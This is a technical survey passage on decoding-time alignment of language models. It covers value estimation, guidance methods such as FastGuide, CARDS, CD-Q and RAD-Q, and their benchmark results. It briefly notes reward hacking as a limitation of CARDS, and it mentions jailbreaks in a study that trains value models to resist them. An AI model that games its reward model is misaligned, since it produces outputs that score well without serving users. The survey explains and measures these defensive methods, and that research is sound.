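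The predicted image is an average of all the images that the noisy state could still become, and the reward of an average can differ from the average reward. Suppose the final sample is a number x, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the reward is x². Both outcomes have a reward of 1, so the true value is 1. But the predicted sample is their mean, 0, which has a reward of 0 and can never be the final sample. If the reward were 1 − x², the error would go the other way, and the decoder would be guided toward a predicted reward of 1 even though both possible final samples have a reward of 0.

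For a smooth reward, the gap is roughly half the reward's second derivative times the variance of the possible outcomes, so it shrinks as denoising proceeds. Once +1 has a probability of 0.99, the predicted sample is 0.98 and its score is 0.96, close to the true value of 1. The predicted sample is least reliable in the early steps, when the overall composition is still undecided.

A linear reward removes this gap, but the predicted sample's score then matches the average reward, not the soft value. If the reward is x itself, the predicted sample scores 0, while the soft value is 0.43 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 0.1.

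Uehara and colleagues describe two alternatives that require training. The first trains a value model on the final rewards of many complete runs, with exp(r/β) as the target. The second, soft Q-learning, fits the value at each step to the current estimate for the next step, over several rounds. Both estimate the soft value itself, so with enough data and a flexible network they avoid the error of scoring an average. Rare high rewards dominate the first method's target, as they do with rollouts, and the second method can pass errors from one step's estimate to the next.

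How a decoder uses the value estimate also affects how much computation it needs. Classifier guidance shifts each denoising step along the gradient of the estimated value, so it needs a differentiable scorer. In molecular design, the reward often comes from a physics simulation that provides no gradient. The decoder can instead draw several candidates for the next state and choose among them with probability proportional to exp(v/β), which requires one value estimate per candidate. Sequential Monte Carlo runs many samples in parallel and periodically replaces poor ones with copies of good ones. This moves computation to promising samples, but under strong guidance the whole batch can collapse into copies of one sample, so Uehara and colleagues prefer separate selection for each sample when the aim is to maximise reward. The approaches can also be combined, with a rough differentiable model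 used to propose candidates and the accurate simulation used to score them.

### Reusing guidance for several tokens

Diffusion language models also work with predicted completions. At each pass, the decoder provisionally fills in the masked positions, scores the full text with the reward model, and uses the gradient to adjust the token probabilities. Existing methods fill the gaps with sampled tokens, averages of the vectors that represent the possible tokens, or a mixture. An averaged vector might not correspond to any word, so the reward model may again be scoring something that cannot occur in a finished text.

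Ordinary guided decoding repeats this calculation for every token. *FastGuide* computes the guidance once for up to eight positions where the model is confident, then fills them one at a time. After each token, it updates the base model's probabilities with a partial pass that takes little compute, but keeps the old guidance. If the model's confidence in a token has fallen below 0.5, the position stays masked until the next round, when *FastGuide* computes new guidance. This saves up to seven of every eight guidance calculations, but fewer when many positions stay masked.

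Reusing old guidance changed the token probabilities little at confident positions, but reusing the base model's probabilities lowered quality. Tokens chosen separately may not fit together, and guidance raised the share of prompts with at least one clashing pair from 58% to 90%. In one example, another parallel decoder under guidance wrote 5² where the calculation required 8² and gave a wrong final answer.

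The paper tests two models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. Every method in the table generates four outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The numbers in parentheses are scores from 1 to 5 given by a separate judge model. The recovered gain refers to the reward.

| Model and benchmark | Unguided | Guidance at every token | FastGuide | Recovered gain | Speed-up over full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
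| Dream, JudgeBench | 1.52 (3.97) | 2.53 (4.05) | 2.08 (4.02) | 0.55 | 3.9× |
| Dream, RM-Bench | 4.41 (4.06) | 5.42 (4.15) | 4.70 (4.04) | 0.29 | 3.7× |
| Dream, Reward-Bench-2 | 2.60 (4.18) | 3.39 (4.23) | 3.25 (4.19) | 0.82 | 2.8× |
| LLaDA, JudgeBench | 2.65 (4.05) | 3.23 (4.08) | 2.76 (4.03) | 0.19 | 4.4× |
| LLaDA, RM-Bench | 4.39 (3.94) | 5.25 (4.02) | 4.53 (3.92) | 0.16 | 3.8× |
| LLaDA, Reward-Bench-2 | 2.19 (4.00) | 2.88 (4.05) | 2.58 (4.00) | 0.57 | 3.7× |

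The paper describes FastGuide's quality as similar to that of full guidance, and the two differ by at most 0.11 on the judge's scale. But full guidance gained no more than 0.09 on that scale over unguided best-of-4, and FastGuide's average gain was practically zero. FastGuide takes about as long as unguided best-of-4, so a user who trusts the judge more than the reward model has little reason to choose it. On the reward model's scale, FastGuide beats best-of-4 in all six cases, though its gain is between 16% and 82% of full guidance's.

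### Scoring segments and skipping tokens

A left-to-right decoder can call the reward model less often by scoring a phrase at a time. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) introduces CARDS, which applies rejection sampling to short segments. The base model drafts a segment, the reward model scores the text so far, and the decoder either accepts the segment or draws another. CARDS uses the base model's uncertainty to choose where segments end, so that each is a unit of meaning. The reward model still scores unfinished text, but text that stops at a natural boundary should be easier to judge than text that stops mid-phrase.

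The reduction in reward calls depends on segment length and the number of rejected drafts. If a 128-token response consists of eight segments and each takes three attempts, the decoder makes 24 reward calls, compared with 1,280 when it scores ten candidates at every token. The paper reports better alignment with less computation. Its stated limitations are that an inaccurate reward model remains the bottleneck and can lead to reward hacking, and that segments of varying length are awkward to process in batches.

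Sparse junction steering, a method from Hu and colleagues, skips the value model for most tokens. It assumes that a value model exists but takes too much compute to run at every step. Before each token, the decoder computes the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, usually about 1.0, the value model scores the ten most likely tokens and the decoder applies the usual rule. Otherwise, the decoder samples from the base model unchanged.

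Skipping a query can do little harm when the base model is already confident. Suppose β = 1 and one of two tokens has a value advantage of 1. If the base model gives each token a probability of 0.5, guidance raises the higher-valued one to 0.73. If the base model gives that token only 0.01, guidance raises it to 0.027, so the query barely changes the choice. With β = 0.25, the same query raises it from 0.01 to 0.36. If the advantage was a scoring error, the decoder now has about a one-in-three chance of picking a token that the base model considered very unlikely. Skipping positions where the base model is confident should therefore help most when guidance is strong and the value model is noisy. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that lowering β made two Qwen3 models markedly worse on general instructions when every token was guided, while sparse guidance tolerated a smaller β.

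The best results generally came from steering 20% to 80% of the tokens, which avoids 80% to 20% of the calls to the value model. GPT-4o graded some of the runs from 1 to 10, as a check independent of the reward model.

| Model and task | Unguided | Every token | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
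| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

On harmful requests, sparse steering recovered 92% to 101% of the gain from steering every token. On general instructions, it scored higher than full steering for all three models, though by small margins for two of them. Choosing tokens at random did worse than choosing them by entropy, so the benefit depends partly on which tokens are steered. Steering only the first tokens worked fairly well on harmful requests but not on general instructions, where high-entropy tokens are spread more evenly through the response.

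Hu and colleagues estimate that steering 20% of tokens matches best-of-8 with a quarter of the computation, because computing ten value scores at a fifth of the positions averages two per token. Including the base model's own pass raises this to three per token, against eight for best-of-8. Best-of-8 must also score its eight finished responses, so the saving is probably closer to a factor of three. In measured running time, best-of-n with sparse steering sampled 5.5 to 18.9 times faster than best-of-n alone at equal quality, but it needed about twice the memory to hold the value model.

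Entropy can also be low where the choice of token matters. If a base model is nearly certain to open its reply to a harmful request with "Sure", entropy is low at that point, so the decoder would accept the word without querying the value model.

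## Training a scorer for unfinished text in advance

A developer who can query the reward model before deployment can run rollouts once and train a second model to predict their rewards. The decoder then queries this model, the prefix scorer, instead of the reward model. This also works for a reward that needs an answer key, as long as the training questions have one.

The usual recipe has four steps:

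1. The base model writes one or more responses to each of many training prompts.
2. The reward model scores every finished response.
3. The developer splits each response into its prefixes and gives every prefix a label, which in the simplest version is the score of the whole response.
4. A network learns to predict the label from the prefix, typically by minimising the squared error.

Scoring 100,000 responses of 128 tokens each takes 100,000 reward calls and yields 12.8 million labelled prefixes. Rollout guidance with ten candidates per token would use the same number of calls to generate 78 responses.

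### Why the final result can label an early prefix

Every prefix of a response, from the first word to the last, gets the same label, even though a good opening can precede a bad ending. The regression accounts for this by averaging. Suppose a prefix occurs m times in the training data, with final rewards r₁ to rₘ. The squared error of a prediction v is the sum of (v − rᵢ)², which is smallest when v equals the average of the rewards. The best prediction is therefore the average final reward from that prefix, which makes the scorer a value model.

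*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) applies this argument to problems where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the probability that the base model will finish correctly. The paper contrasts these outcome labels with process supervision, which labels each step as correct or incorrect. A scorer trained on step labels learns to judge the work done so far, which may contain no errors and still not lead to a correct answer.

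The Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, shows the difference between correctness labels and outcome labels. Starting from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. The step 10 − 4 = 6 is also correct, and it leaves 6, 9 and 13, which can, since 6 × (13 − 9) = 24. The two steps therefore get the same correctness label but different outcome labels.

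The averaging argument requires each prefix to recur often enough to average over. But most long prefixes occur only once, and a network that memorised its training data would return their labels. Useful forecasts therefore depend on the network generalising from similar prefixes, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that it does. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 78.7% of the games when the scorer chose among 20 candidates per step, compared with 11% when the model always took the most likely token and 11.7% by majority vote over 100 complete attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the method reached 84.7% with 100 candidates per step.

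Two years earlier, Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, had trained prefix scorers for attributes such as formality. Their classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, and the decoder multiplies each token's base probability by that estimate. By Bayes' rule, the rescaled product is the base model's probability for the token, given that the finished text has the attribute. The soft value leads to the same rule, because if the reward is zero for texts with the attribute and minus infinity for all others, exp(r/β) is 1 or 0, and its average over completions is the probability of the attribute. For such an all-or-nothing requirement, a perfectly accurate classifier would reach the target distribution exactly.

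In the most demanding test, GPT-2 Medium received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Three classifiers, one for each requirement, were trained on 10 million samples of GPT-2's ordinary text, which contained almost no correct couplets.

FUDGE met all three requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model. Its lines show some planning. With three syllables left in a line that had to rhyme with "fear", it wrote "pretty clear" rather than writing "clear" immediately, which would have put the rhyme too early. An automatic grammaticality score fell from 0.52 to 0.44, the same as the fine-tuned model's score.

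Couplets suit this kind of training because a rule-based checker supplies the labels without error. The decoder considers only the 200 most likely tokens, so it can miss a suitable word that the base model ranks lower. An ordinary scorer needs a separate evaluation for each of these candidates, which is practical here because the classifiers are tiny. Later architectures such as RAD reduce the computation this step requires with larger scorers.

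### Final rewards or the scorer's own next estimate

A final reward is a noisy label for an early prefix because it depends on everything the base model wrote afterwards. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares it with a less noisy alternative called CD-Q. CD-Q labels a prefix with the scorer's own current estimate one token later, averaged over the base model's next-token probabilities, and uses the actual reward only for finished responses.

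Suppose the base model continues a prefix with token A 70% of the time and token B 30% of the time, and the scorer currently rates the two resulting prefixes 0.2 and 0.8. The CD-Q label for the original prefix is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, whichever token the training response contains. A label taken from the final reward might instead be 0 or 1. But the CD-Q label is only as accurate as the two estimates it averages, which are arbitrary at the start of training. Accurate values spread backward from the end of the text only over many updates.

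The two labels also need different data. Final rewards average to the right value only if the base model generated the responses. CD-Q can learn from text from other sources, such as old chat logs, because its averaging already uses the base model's probabilities, but it needs access to those probabilities throughout training.

Mudgal and colleagues used each scorer in two ways. Token-wise decoding adjusts the probability of every candidate token, as in the standard rule. Block-wise decoding has the base model generate K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, then repeats the process. Both the base model and the scorers were versions of PaLM 2-XXS, a small model from Google.

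In the first task, the reward was the length of the response, so errors in a reward model could not affect the result. Block-wise CD-Q with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. The researchers' upper bound on the divergence helps explain this. Each choice among K drafts contributes at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.96 for K = 6 and 2.93 for K = 50. Three successive choices among six drafts can therefore move the output about as far from the base model as one choice among 50, and they require far less text.

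Block-wise decoding did much worse on this task when the scorer was trained on final-reward labels. When the researchers asked both scorers to predict the length of finished responses, this scorer gave noisier predictions, which they suspect caused the gap. The length of a finished response is not a noisy label, so the noise must have come from training the same network on unfinished text. With token-by-token decoding, both scorers gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than fine-tuning with DPO.

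In helpful and harmless dialogue, judged by a larger language model, token-wise guidance did little better than the fine-tuned models. Both block-wise versions improved the win rate substantially, but neither matched best-of-K with the original reward model. Block-wise CD-Q also fell short of best-of-K on summaries. Smaller blocks generally worsened the trade-off in dialogue, where the largest blocks tested were 32 tokens long.

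The dialogue scorers were also worse than the reward model at judging finished text. They picked the human-preferred response in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. Guessing gives 50%, so they kept roughly three fifths of the reward model's advantage over chance. The two kinds of label produced almost the same accuracy. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. Another possible reason is that the scorers were trained on replies to Reddit conversations but tested on pairs from a different dialogue dataset.

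Wang and colleagues reran the method with CD-Q labels on newer models in 2026 and compared it with ARGS, which applies the reward model directly to unfinished text. With Qwen3-8B, the trained scorer raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 on dialogue and from 2.95 to 3.10 on Reddit-style questions. ARGS reached 3.23 and 3.26, so the trained scorer achieved 70% and 48% of the gain from ARGS. With Llama3-8B, the trained scorer did not improve on the base model, while ARGS raised the reward from −0.24 to 1.87 and from 1.62 to 2.97.

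This comparison favours ARGS, because the same reward model guided it and graded the results. ARGS also ran an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each candidate, while the trained scorer used the base model's last hidden state. Still, a scorer trained on prefixes can perform worse than a good reward model that wasn't trained on them. When Wang and colleagues rescaled the training rewards before fitting the scorer, to exaggerate the difference between responses above and below the threshold, Qwen's results rose to 3.23 and 3.37. The rescaling is done once, offline, and adds no computation during decoding.

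A value model's forecasts should in principle depend on which language model finishes the text. A half-finished proof, for example, is worth more if a stronger mathematician finishes it. Yet when Mudgal and colleagues applied their CD-Q scorers to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, the results were on par with best-of-K, which uses the actual reward. They did not train new scorers for the larger models, so it is unknown how much performance was lost in the transfer. All the models also came from one family, and the reward was response length, which may depend less on the writer's ability than the quality of a proof does.

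The scorer also worked on a DPO-tuned version of the base model. On that model, block-wise decoding with eight drafts gave a result similar to that of 32 drafts on the untuned model. With four drafts, its dialogue win rate equalled that of best-of-4 on the tuned model, even though only best-of-4 could query the reward model.

### The average reward and the soft value

A scorer trained on either kind of label learns the average final reward, but exact guidance requires the soft value. The soft value is never lower than the average, and the gap between them grows as the rewards of the completions vary more. When the variation is small compared with β, the gap is roughly the variance divided by 2β.

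With stronger guidance, the difference can reverse a ranking. Take β = 0.1 and two prefixes:

| Prefix | Completions | Average reward | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Safe | always 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The risky prefix has a lower average than the safe one but a higher soft value, because the decoder can still steer the rest of the response towards the good completion, though this incurs some KL penalty.

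The loss can be large. Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either prefix, and a single further token decides whether the risky one earns its reward. Exact guidance chooses the risky prefix 99.7% of the time and almost always earns 1. Guidance by averages chooses it only 27% of the time, so its average reward is 0.42, even though it chooses the second token just as well. After subtracting the KL penalty, exact guidance scores 0.70 and guidance by averages scores 0.34. The problem disappears with weaker guidance, because the soft value also ranks the safe prefix higher once β exceeds about 0.66.

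Mudgal and colleagues prove that guidance by the average reward is optimal for an objective that optimises one token at a time and assumes the base model writes everything after it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the same guidance can fail when the objective is to optimise the whole response with a single KL penalty, which is the objective behind the target distribution. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-wise formulation is more restrictive.

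If the reward is always 0 or 1, the average is the probability of success p, and the soft value is β × log(1 − p + p × exp(1/β)). Both rank prefixes in the same order, because the soft value rises with p, but they can differ greatly in how strongly they favour one token. Suppose β = 0.1 and one token leads to a correct answer 1% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. Exact guidance multiplies the first token's odds by 9.6, while guidance by averages multiplies them by only 1.09. On hard problems that the base model rarely solves, a scorer can therefore predict the average accurately and still provide almost no guidance. With success rates of 90% and 80%, guidance by averages favours the better token too strongly, multiplying its odds by 2.7 instead of 1.125.

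A developer with an accurate success predictor can correct this simply by applying the formula to its output. For other rewards, Zhou and colleagues divide the range of rewards into bins and train the scorer to predict the probability that the final reward will fall into each. The decoder averages exp(r/β) over the bins to get the soft value. The same scorer works for any β, whereas one trained directly on exp(r/β) would need retraining for each value. Rare high rewards are still a problem, as they are for rollouts.

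The correction matters more on some tasks than others. Zhou and colleagues report that guidance by the soft value gave higher accuracy and lower KL divergence than Controlled Decoding on GSM8K. They also tested a puzzle in which a language model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Ordinary training leaves the model guessing the first step. Guidance by the soft value raised accuracy to nearly 100%, but Controlled Decoding, which uses the average, did about as well.

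*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) instead uses the value as a hard cut-off. It removes every token whose value is below a threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The paper shows that, under suitable conditions, this tolerates errors in the value better than exponential weighting does. With exponential weighting at β = 0.1, overrating a token by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 2.7, whatever its value. With a cut-off, an error matters only if it moves the token across the threshold, in which case the token is wrongly kept or removed.

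### Scoring text that the base model rarely writes

A prefix scorer is trained on text that the base model writes without guidance, but guidance leads to text that the base model seldom writes. Changes in token probabilities compound quickly. Suppose guidance raises the probability of five successive tokens from 0.2 to 0.7 each. The guided model would write that five-token opening in 17% of its responses, but the base model would write it in only 0.03%, or about three of 10,000 training responses to the same prompt. The scorer would therefore have few examples for learning to score text that begins this way. Errors on such prefixes can also accumulate over a long response.

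*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this mismatch by collecting new training data with guidance switched on. Its method, Iterative Value Refinement, first trains a value model in the usual way, but with four sampled responses per prompt. This value model then guides the base model (β = 0.5) as it generates a second set of responses. The reward model scores these, and the value model is trained again on the new labels. The standard setup uses two rounds.

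The researchers compared the methods using block-wise beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends each with several drafts. The baselines included ARGS, VAS, and a FUDGE-style scorer trained on final rewards. VAS uses training labels that mix final rewards with the scorer's later estimates. The base models were a 3-billion-parameter Llama for summaries and an 8-billion-parameter Llama for dialogue, and the value model had 1 billion parameters.

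| Scorer | Summaries, average reward | Dialogue, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Iterative Value Refinement, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Iterative Value Refinement, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Unguided summaries scored 3.2, so training on guided text contributed only 0.05 of a total gain of 1.1. It added more in dialogue, 0.3. Dialogue responses could be up to 128 tokens long and summaries up to 64. This is consistent with the mismatch growing with length, but the base models and tasks also differed.

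The benefit of more rounds levelled off quickly. In a separate test on dialogue, the reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. Sampling more responses per prompt also helped. Results improved clearly at four responses but little more at five.

GPT-4 preferred the refined method's dialogue responses to the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons, compared with 72.5% for DPO, 68.5% for VAS and 64.9% for FUDGE. These comparisons are a useful check on the scores in the table, which came from the same reward model that supplied the training labels. But the method used an estimated eight times as much training computation as FUDGE or VAS, and half as much as DPO. A FUDGE scorer trained on eight responses per prompt would be a fairer baseline. The small gain from a fifth response suggests that more unguided text would not have closed the gap in dialogue, though the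 researchers did not test this.

Results under stronger guidance also suggest a mismatch. On summaries, the rewards of ARGS, FUDGE and VAS fell once the average KL divergence per token exceeded 0.4, while the refined scorer still achieved a reward of about 3.5 at 0.8. A mismatch would produce this pattern, but so would a scorer that was inaccurate everywhere. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the scorer's errors on unguided and guided text before and after retraining, but Liu, Li and colleagues instead infer the mismatch from the rewards. Wang and colleagues (2026) test a different shift by applying a scorer trained on Reddit-style questions to dialogue and harmful requests, where it still outperformed the baselines.

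Retraining on guided text also changes the labels: the guided model writes the whole response, so the scorer learns the average reward of guided completions. In the example with the risky and safe prefixes, guided completions of the risky one average almost 1. The new labels would correct the reversed ranking. But like the estimates in Transfer Q⋆, they omit the KL penalty, so they overshoot the soft value of 0.77.

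Zhou and colleagues avoid this by switching models partway through each response. The guided model writes up to a randomly chosen point, the base model finishes the response, and only prefixes from that point on enter the training data. The scorer is thus trained on prefixes that guidance reaches, while the labels still describe the base model's completions, as the definition of the soft value requires. Repeating the process keeps the training prefixes matched to the current guidance, but every round requires new reward calls. Either remedy must therefore be complete before access to the reward model ends.

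A value model can sometimes guide a model well even if it was trained on another model's text. Liu, Li and colleagues used a value model built for a 3-billion-parameter Llama to guide the 1-billion and 8-billion versions. The reward rose by 11.5 points for the smaller model and 12.8 for the larger, compared with 11.8 for the 3-billion model. They also trained two value models to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, using responses from a safety-trained Llama for one and from an uncensored version for the other.

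| Base model | Safe responses, unguided | Scorer trained on the safety-trained model | Scorer trained on the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained Llama-3 | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored Llama-3 | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The scorer trained on the uncensored model's responses did better on both models, though the difference on the safety-trained model was only about three responses across 200 test prompts. The researchers suggest that the uncensored model's responses made better training data because they were more varied. The rates of unsafe responses without guidance support this. They were about 35% for the uncensored model and 7% for the safety-trained model, so the uncensored model's scorer saw roughly five times as many examples of what to avoid.

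## Scoring every next token in one pass

A value model that reads the text up to and including a candidate token has to run once for every candidate. With 20 candidates at each of 128 positions, one response takes 2,560 runs. A scorer can instead read the prefix once at each position and return a score for every token in the vocabulary, as a language model does with probabilities. This cuts the runs to 128 but restricts which scores the model can represent.

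### What it costs to read each candidate

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduces the computation in each run but not the number of runs. It scores the 20 or 50 most likely tokens with a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model whose output layer is replaced with one that returns a single number. The scorer reads from left to right, so its stored results for the prefix stay valid when a token is added, and each candidate requires processing only one new token. Without this storage, the 2,560 runs would process about 165,000 tokens instead of 2,560.

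RAD learns from human-written comments and reviews with labels y between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Every prefix gets the label of the whole text, as is usual for prefix scorers. For a text of l tokens, the loss is

Σ t × (r_t − y)² / (l(l + 1)/2),

where r_t is the prediction after t tokens and the sum runs from t = 1 to l. The factor t makes longer prefixes count more, so the last prefix of a 20-token text has 20 times the weight of the first. The denominator also favours short texts. If the same opening occurs in a 10-token text and a 20-token text, the shorter text's label gets 3.8 times the weight. The scorer therefore learns a weighted average over human-written endings, which can differ from the average over the base model's own completions.

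Deng and Raffel estimate the added computation in arithmetic operations. Their scorer, GPT-2 Small, uses about 0.17 billion per token, so scoring 20 candidates takes 3.4 billion. GPT-2 Large, their main base model, uses 1.42 billion per token, so guidance raises the total to 3.4 times the unguided figure. With LLaMA 65B, which uses about 129 billion, the same scorer raises the total to only 1.03 times. These figures are operation counts, not measured times. They also leave out the memory for separate copies of the scorer's stored results, which Deng and Raffel acknowledge slows decoding.

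By the same arithmetic, running the scorer once per token would lower the two figures to about 1.12 and 1.001. The reduction is large when the scorer is close in size to the base model or the decoder considers many candidates, and trivial when a tiny scorer guides a very large model.

### A prefix score plus a token score

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, built a one-pass version of RAD called RAD-Q. It reads the prefix x and produces a hidden state h(x), a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each token v already has an embedding e(v), another list of d numbers. The score is

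r(v given x) = h(x)·w + h(x)·W e(v),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and w (a vector) and W (a d × d matrix) are learned. The first term scores the prefix, and the second estimates how much the token changes that score. W e(v) does not depend on the prefix, so the software can compute it once for the whole vocabulary. After that, each candidate takes one dot product.

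For example, with a width of 2 and w = (0.2, 0.4), W e(v) might be (0.3, 0.2) for "great" and (−0.4, 0.1) for "awful". If the prefix "The food was" gives h = (1, 0.5), the prefix term is 0.4, "great" scores 0.8 and "awful" scores 0.05. If "The food was anything but" gives h = (−1, 1), "great" scores 0.1 and "awful" scores 0.7, so the ranking of the two words can reverse when the context reverses the meaning.

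The prefix term is the same for every candidate, so only the token term steers the text. But training covers only the token that came next in each text, so the scores of other tokens are poorly determined. Troshin and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the token term towards zero for randomly drawn tokens. With this penalty, a model that has learned nothing about the candidates should give them all nearly the same score, which leaves the base model's probabilities nearly unchanged.

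The scorer must share the base model's vocabulary because it returns one score per vocabulary entry. RAD can work around a mismatch by retokenising the text, but this may make the guidance less effective. At equal guidance strength, RAD cut average maximum toxicity from 0.384 to 0.148 on GPT-2 Large but only from 0.337 to 0.232 on LLaMA 65B. Deng and Raffel suspect that the different tokenisation distorted the scores.

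### The rank limit

Imagine all of RAD-Q's scores in a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. The formula can be rewritten as h(x)·a(v), with a(v) = w + W e(v), so the row for prefix x is

h₁(x) × (row of all a₁ values) + … + h_d(x) × (row of all a_d values).

These d rows are the same for every prefix, and only their weights in the sum depend on the prefix. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all its rows, so this table has rank at most d. For GPT-2 Small, d is 768, while the table has about 50,000 columns. More training or a better way of computing h(x) cannot raise this limit. RAD avoids it by passing each candidate through all the scorer's layers together with the prefix.

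Troshin and colleagues give an example of a reward that needs a high rank. A filter allows some full names and blocks others, and the reward is 1 for a text with an allowed name and 0 for a text with a blocked one. The prefix ends in a first name, and the candidates are last names. A question mark stands for a first and last name pair missing from the data.

| Prefix ends in | Baker | Cole | Diaz |
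|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a model of width 2 could produce this table, some weighted sum of the three rows, with weights that are not all zero, would be zero in every column. Only Ana's row is nonzero in the Baker column, so Ana's weight must be zero. Of the other two rows, only Ben's is nonzero in the Cole column, so Ben's weight must be zero too. The Diaz column then forces Eva's weight to be zero. No such sum exists, whatever numbers replace the question marks, so the table needs width 3. The same pattern with n names needs width n.

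To test this, the researchers built such a table with 1,024 names, more than the width of GPT-2 Small. RAD fitted it with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's error stayed above 0.0001. Even an error of 0.0001 matters here because nearly all of the table's 524,800 known entries are 0. A model would have that error if it scored about 52 of the 1,024 allowed names as 0 and every other known entry perfectly.

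The limit rules out an exact fit, but an approximate fit is often good enough for decoding. One way to get one is to assign each of the 1,024 pairs its own random direction in a 768-dimensional space and score a first and last name by how closely their directions align. Allowed pairs score 1, and the others typically score within about 0.036 of 0. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.036 changes a token's odds by a factor of 1.4, and the allowed name still stands out. At β = 0.01, within the range RAD uses, the same error changes the odds by a factor of 37 and could badly distort the choice among the remaining tokens.

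### Measured ranks and the loss from distillation

For toxicity and sentiment, Troshin and colleagues found that the full scorer makes little use of its extra freedom. They computed complete rows of RAD's table for random samples of training prefixes, and the measured rank tended to stay below the model's width. But with 32-bit numbers and 50,000 columns, the standard cut-off for measuring rank discards any pattern less than about 0.6% as strong as the strongest one. The strongest pattern may mostly reflect differences between prefixes, which do not affect decoding, so some discarded patterns could still matter under strong guidance.

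They also tested how low a rank could fit the training labels. A table of rank 256 fitted the toxicity labels with a mean squared error of 0.000034 and the sentiment labels with 0.00034. However, most prefixes occur only once, and a row with one known entry is trivial to fit by repeating that entry across the row. The labels are therefore compatible with a low-rank reward but cannot be used to detect a high-rank one. The researchers leave open whether some kinds of toxicity need a higher rank.

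The decoding experiments are a more direct test. One version of RAD-Q was trained to reproduce RAD's scores (distillation), and another was trained on the original labels. RAD and both versions of RAD-Q were used to guide GPT-2 Large through continuations of up to 20 tokens, with 20 candidates per token. The same β can give stronger guidance with one scorer than with another, so the table compares them at equal perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. The RAD-Q figures and RAD's sentiment figure are interpolated between reported settings.

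| Scorer | Runs per token | Toxicity at perplexity 12.6 | Toxicity at perplexity 15.0 | Positive continuations of negative prompts at perplexity 20.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD (teacher) | 20 | 0.149 | 0.115 | 48% |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 1 | 0.162 | 0.128 | 55% |
| RAD-Q, trained on labels | 1 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 43% |

Deng and Raffel measured a toxicity of 0.384 for unguided text. Relative to that baseline, the distilled scorer achieves about 95% of the teacher's reduction in toxicity, and the scorer trained on labels achieves 87% to 90%. Perspective API, which rates toxicity, changed between the two studies, but RAD's toxicity scores stayed nearly the same, so the baseline is probably still usable. On sentiment, where no unguided continuation of a negative prompt was positive, the distilled scorer achieves 115% of the teacher's improvement and the scorer trained on labels achieves 90%.

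The size of the loss also depends on how one measures fluency. Under the strongest guidance, the distilled scorer and its teacher reached almost the same toxicity (0.097 and 0.099), but the distilled scorer's text had much higher perplexity (24.5 against 19.1). The distilled scorer did better on MAUVE (0.75 against 0.69), which measures how closely the guided texts as a group resemble unguided ones.

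Distillation probably helps because the teacher gives one consistent score for each prefix and token, whereas the same short opening appears in the raw data with many conflicting labels. Troshin and colleagues suggest this but do not test it. It would not explain how a student can beat its teacher on sentiment, though the low rank and the penalty on random tokens may have kept the student from copying some of the teacher's errors.

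RAD-Q also took less time per token than RAD on a single graphics card. The number of scorer runs no longer depends on the number of candidates, so the decoder can consider 200 tokens with almost the same compute as 40.

### Scoring a prefix by its best continuation

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, use the single pass to change the training target as well. Their reward model, FaRMA, has the architecture of an ordinary language model, but its outputs are scores for all next tokens. Training alternates between two losses:

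1. On pairs of finished responses, it minimises −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)), the usual reward-model loss, with V the model's score.
2. On prefixes of preferred responses, it minimises ½ × (V(prefix) − max V(prefix with one more token))², where the maximum runs over the whole vocabulary.

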